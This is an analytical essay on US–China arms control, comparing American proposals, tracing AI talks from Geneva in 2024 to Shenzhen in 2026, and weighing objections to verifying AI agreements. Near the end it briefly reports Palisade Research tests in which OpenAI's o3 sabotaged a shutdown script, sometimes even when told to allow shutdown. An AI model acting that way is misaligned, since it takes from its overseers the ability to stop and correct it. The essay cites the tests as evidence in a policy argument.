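American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That September, China declined to sign a multinational declaration in Seoul that called for humans to keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

Tong Zhao suggested several reasons for China's reluctance, according to APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry 'Impedes' Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. Beijing might fear pressure to reveal more about its nuclear weapons and command systems. It might also be protesting American controls on chip exports, or avoiding a mostly Western-led event hosted by a US ally. Zhao thought it hard to tell how much the nuclear clause mattered, because the declaration contained many other commitments on military AI that China was not ready to make.

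Two months later, in Lima, Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that humans, not AI, should make decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. China accepted in a bilateral statement a principle that it had just declined to endorse in a longer multinational text. This gives some support to Rose's preference for modest steps and political agreements. But the statement is not binding, and as RSIS points out, it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves out AI in early warning and the rest of nuclear command, which Rose wants a future framework to consider.

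In October 2025, RSIS thought further steps were unlikely in the short term, but talks resumed sooner than expected, though on AI safety in general. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Trump and Xi agreed on a new round at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This gives Washington a reason to talk even if no agreement follows, but it also gives Beijing a reason to be careful about what it says.

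In September, economic officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the Washington summit that followed produced no formal AI agreement. But on 26 September both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, CBS News reported. A few days later, a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to keep talking, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

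Like the 2015 space link, the new AI channel gives officials a known contact before an emergency. But the space link connected the organisations that tracked satellites, while the AI channel grew out of economic talks. It will do little to prevent nuclear accidents unless it reaches the officers who watch for missiles.

The two leaders discussed military AI more directly in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 principle well beyond nuclear weapons.

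The Chinese account in Xiong is vaguer. It includes Xi's call for the two countries to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, but no agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Much depends on what "involved" means, because an officer who has 30 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved but may add little judgement of his own.

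Rose's approach would suggest a modest next step: officials could explain to each other what they mean by human control of military AI, as he proposed in Nanjing that they do for strategic stability. They could do this without disclosing how any system works, but they would have to keep meeting through disputes over other matters. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, for example, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, the kind of measure that Zhao thought had helped keep China from signing in Seoul.

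## How do Rose's proposals compare with other American ones?

Rose starts with conduct because he does not expect China to accept limits on its weapons soon. Other Americans who want China in arms control have made different choices about whether it must join at once, whether limits or conduct should come first, whether commitments should be legally binding, and how to verify them. Rose's position on whether China must join at once hardened between 2019 and 2025, and he has said little about verification.

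### The Trump administration's demand in 2020

In May 2020 Marshall Billingslea, President Trump's new arms control envoy, called for a single accord limiting all American, Russian and Chinese nuclear warheads. It would have covered short-range weapons and warheads in storage, which New START did not limit. Ramesh Thakur, an Australian academic, pointed out in The Japan Times that this would require very intrusive verification. Warheads are small and easy to move, so inspectors would need access to some of the most secret buildings in each country.

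Fu Cong, who headed arms control at China's Foreign Ministry, replied that if the United States came down to China's level, China would be "happy to participate the next day", but added that this was not going to happen. By Thakur's figures the United States had 5,800 warheads and China 320, so an equal ceiling meant either cutting the American arsenal by about 95 per cent or letting China expand its own to 18 times its size.

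In his 2019 Brookings article, Rose called the aim of including China "strategically sound" and complained only that nobody had prepared for it. Events in 2020 supported the complaint. In June, Billingslea was willing to consider extending New START only if there was progress towards a three-way agreement with strong verification, according to the Arms Control Association's *No Progress Toward Extending New START*. By late summer, the administration had stopped insisting that China take part immediately. Reif and Bugos (2020) reported in *U.S. Modifies Arms Control Aims with Russia* that it now wanted an interim framework with Moscow that could include China later.

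This framework would be "politically binding" and would lead to a new treaty (Congressional Research Service, 2021). In the autumn Billingslea offered to extend New START "for some period of time" if Russia froze its whole warhead stockpile. He still wanted a format that would suit the Chinese "when they finally are brought to the negotiating table" (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Disagree on Prospect for Arms Control Deal*). The administration had therefore accepted a political agreement and a later start for China, but it still wanted to begin by counting warheads, which is the hardest thing to verify.

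### Kroenig and Massa's options

*Toward Trilateral Arms Control* (Kroenig and Massa, 2021) examines terms that the United States, Russia and China might all accept. Kroenig and Massa wrote it for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, after a workshop with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. They considered six kinds of agreement and found a serious problem with most of them. A treaty fixing the existing balance would have given the United States and Russia 1,550 warheads each and China little more than 200. They expected China to refuse, partly because such a treaty would recall the "unequal treaties" that Western powers forced on it before 1949. Equal limits would mean either cutting the American and Russian arsenals deeply or approving a Chinese build-up.

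One of their more inventive options was a US–Russian treaty with two ceilings. Both countries would keep the limit of 1,550 until China agreed to a verifiable freeze, and then a lower limit would take effect. China would get the American and Russian reductions it has long demanded, without giving up any weapons. This bargain has become harder for Washington to accept since 2021, because China now has about 620 warheads, about three times as many as it had then. The United States would have to cut its own forces while accepting this larger Chinese force.

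James Acton, Thomas MacDonald and Pranay Vaddi of the Carnegie Endowment proposed that the United States, China and perhaps Russia stop producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Massa thought China probably had enough plutonium for 400 warheads, and 800 at most, so a cutoff would have allowed China some growth but not parity. The United States could probably detect renewed production with its own satellites and other sensors, so inspectors would not have to see Chinese warheads or learn where the missiles were. But China had previously been unwilling to accept such a ban, and its arsenal has since passed 400 warheads.

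To make an agreement more attractive to Beijing, Kroenig and Massa suggested that the United States might acknowledge mutual vulnerability, a step that neither of Rose's plans includes. Citing Tong Zhao, they also suggested counting missile defences against offensive limits, so that China could have one extra missile for every four American ground-based interceptors. The 44 interceptors in place today would entitle China to 11 extra missiles, and a shield with 1,000 interceptors would entitle it to 250 at the same rate. Rose's idea of limiting space-based interceptors would avoid this increase, but Washington would have to give up part of the shield.

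The two men's recommended first steps closely resemble Rose's. They wanted three-way talks on strategic stability, notice of missile launches, and Chinese participation in US–Russian inspection visits. They also suggested two pledges on emerging technologies that Rose has not proposed: not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear command and control, and not to interfere with satellites that detect missile launches. The first pledge would also cover an attack carried out with AI, so negotiators would not have to define AI or inspect it.

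| Proposal | Must China join at once? | Limits or conduct first? | Form of commitment | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose, 2019 | No | Conduct | Mostly talks and norms | Little detail; China would observe an inspection |
| Trump administration, spring 2020 | Yes | Limits on all warheads | Accord to replace New START | Very intrusive inspections |
| Trump administration, from August 2020 | No, but the format must suit China | Limits on all warheads | Political framework, then a treaty | More verification than under New START |
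| Kroenig and Massa, 2021 | No | Conduct, then limits | Treaties or political agreements | Visits, satellites and other national sensors |
| Rose, 2025 | Any future agreement must include it | Stability, possibly with limits on heavy MIRVed missiles | Political agreements | Not specified |

### Rose's 2025 plan and his verdicts on three presidents

In 2019 Rose wanted to bring China in "over the longer term". By 2025 he was writing in Just Security that the era of bilateral arms control with Russia was over. This brought him closer to Billingslea's original demand, though he expected little progress soon and did not share Billingslea's interest in counting every warhead. He wanted negotiators to focus on reducing the risk of miscalculation, escalation and accidental use.

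Rose presented the plan as a response to nearly two decades of failure, in which he included the records of Obama, Trump and Biden.

Rose's charge that Trump had no credible plan to replace the old treaties is a little too simple. By the end of 2020, Billingslea had a plan that included a freeze, verification and a place for China. But it was not credible in practice, because China never agreed to take part and the talks with Russia produced no deal before Trump left office.

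Rose complains that Biden missed the chance for a fundamental review, but he does not mention the 2024 Lima statement on AI and nuclear weapons, made about half a year before his article appeared. It is the agreement that best fits his own advice, because it was a political commitment about conduct, covered an emerging technology, and was made without waiting for Russia.

### After New START

The second Trump administration has adopted much of this thinking. When New START expired in February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* called this position a repeat of the "failed 2020 gambit", in which Washington made progress with Russia depend on a three-way deal. The criticism also applies to Rose's 2025 plan, because if every future agreement must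 include Beijing, China can block limits on Russian weapons by refusing to take part.

*Arms Control Is Not Dead Yet*, an article republished by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, recommends parallel negotiations with China and Russia instead. Washington could then discuss short-range weapons with Moscow and crisis communications with Beijing without first getting all three countries to agree on one agenda. Rose would answer that the United States cannot safely accept limits with Russia while China has none. That is a good argument against a long-term ceiling on American forces, but a much weaker one against a launch-notification agreement or a short freeze.

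Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, side with Rose in this dispute. They call bilateral frameworks "structurally inadequate" now that China is emerging as a third nuclear superpower. They think an agreement is unlikely in the near term but that negotiating could still serve American interests, according to Atlantic Council's *Marine published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2026). CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* also combines new weapons with diplomacy, as Rose does, recommending that the United States modernise and perhaps expand its arsenal while seeking agreements with both rivals.

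Rose has given up on treaties more than the others have. Billingslea treated a political agreement as a step toward a treaty, and Kroenig and Massa were open to either. Rose thinks political agreements may be the best the United States can get, and he would judge them by whether they make war less likely, even if they remove no warheads.

But Peczeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Back from the Brink?*, asked a May workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another American weapons laboratory, what the three governments would discuss. In their November declaration from Shenzhen, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the leaders only reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. They set no limits or means of verification, and did not mention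 AI. That is close to where Rose wanted to begin in 2019.

### The talks on visiting nuclear sites

The proposed visits to nuclear sites go further than anything on Rose's 2019 list. Atwood and Winkie described the Trump administration as pushing for them, but CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reports that a source told CNN the idea came from China. The two sides had discussed visits to the US Energy Department's national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents.

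*US Media: China and the US Are Discussing Mutual Visits to Nuclear Facilities* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, gave more of CNN's account. Officials had also discussed nuclear test sites. The informal contacts took place mainly around meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Reuters could not confirm the report. Guancha presented the idea as a way to build trust and stressed that China still rejected three-way disarmament talks. In March, China had taken diplomats from nearly 20 countries to a nuclear plant in Chongqing, but it was already retired.

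Visits to laboratories could introduce the scientists who would one day have to design inspections, which was part of the purpose of Rose's verification work at NNSA. The visits would not show either side how many warheads the other had. If China did make the first offer, it is less secretive than its public statements suggest, and it may be willing to show selected places long before it will accept a count of its weapons.

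### Could anyone verify an agreement on AI?

A visit would reveal much less about military AI, because software is easy to replace. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, addressed this problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They concluded from earlier bans and limits that success depends on whether countries want restraint and can make it work. Countries give up a weapon more readily if it has little military value or seems especially horrible. Restraint is easier to sustain if the rule is clear, few countries have to agree, and each can tell whether the others are complying.

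On this basis Scharre and Lamberth thought that a ban on all military AI was infeasible but that narrower agreements might work. They considered four ways to verify such agreements: intrusive inspections, rules about a weapon's physical features, rules about behaviour that others can observe, and limits on computing hardware. A rule about behaviour might require uncrewed ships to keep a certain distance from crewed ones, which countries could check by radar without examining the ships' software.

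The uses of AI that concern Rose have few such outward signs. Limiting computing power would not solve this problem either, since a large data centre can serve hospitals or missile forces, and a warning system may need only a small model. Governments would mostly have to trust each other's statements about human control.

Others have proposed more detailed AI agendas than Rose. In *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), also from CNAS, Jacob Stokes, Alexander Sullivan and Noah Greene proposed combining efforts to slow China's military AI with American safeguards and diplomacy, much the same mix of pressure and talks that Rose recommends for nuclear weapons. In its 2026 project, Perry World House looks for ways emerging technology could help reduce nuclear risk, a possibility Rose does not raise when he writes about AI.

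### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They think the AI race results from incompatible political goals, which no agreement about technology can remove. They think China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because slowing everyone down would help it catch up in AI models and advanced chips, where it is behind.

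They argue that American courts and officials would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that nobody enforced it in China. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other parties knew about and did not punish, and with the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. And if the United States stopped working on a banned system while China continued in secret, only China would learn how the system worked and how to defend against it.

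Dodge and Hochberg object to verification on the grounds that AI is not a class of weapon that anyone can count. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They also warn that cooperation spreads technology. After President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace in 1953, other countries gained nuclear technology and trained people for peaceful purposes, and some of both ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and talent, and to develop AI as fast as possible themselves.

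These are serious arguments against a binding limit on AI capabilities, such as a cap on the computing power a country may use to train a model. A country that secretly broke the limit could gain a real advantage over one that complied. Dodge and Hochberg mean their warning to cover political agreements too, but it is much weaker there, because American courts don't enforce such agreements and a president can abandon one in a day. Most norms of behaviour also wouldn't slow American research.

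Arms control proposals can be compared by whether the United States would regret following a rule that China was secretly breaking. It would regret a cap on AI training, but not keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches, which it has its own reasons to do whatever China does. It would also give up little by announcing missile tests in advance. The last two rules are modest, but cheating on them does not put the other side at a disadvantage, the outcome Dodge and Hochberg fear most.

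Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence also gives the two countries a reason to talk. They cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which 79 of 100 runs ended with OpenAI's o3 model sabotaging a script meant to shut it down. It still did so in 7 of 100 runs when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is "incredibly important", yet recommend going as quickly as possible. If AI systems can behave in ways their makers did not intend, each government has an interest in being able to explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack.

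Their preferred policy has a verification problem of its own. They describe chips smuggled through Singapore and Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services as signs that an AI agreement would be unenforceable. But export controls require officials to track the same chips and cloud services. The two tasks are not identical, since the United States can stop a sale without China's permission but cannot inspect a Chinese data centre without it. Still, if Washington can learn to track advanced hardware well enough to deny it to China, some of that knowledge would help to check a future limit. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the part of their article that contains the verification argument.)

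Two of their objections do apply to non-binding norms. An unverifiable promise can make a government complacent, as Versailles did, and technical talks can help a rival. Rose's insistence on military strength partly answers the first objection. The second is harder for him to answer because he wants to begin with technical talks. If American officials explained to their Chinese counterparts how they had made an AI system more reliable, they might help China improve a weapon.
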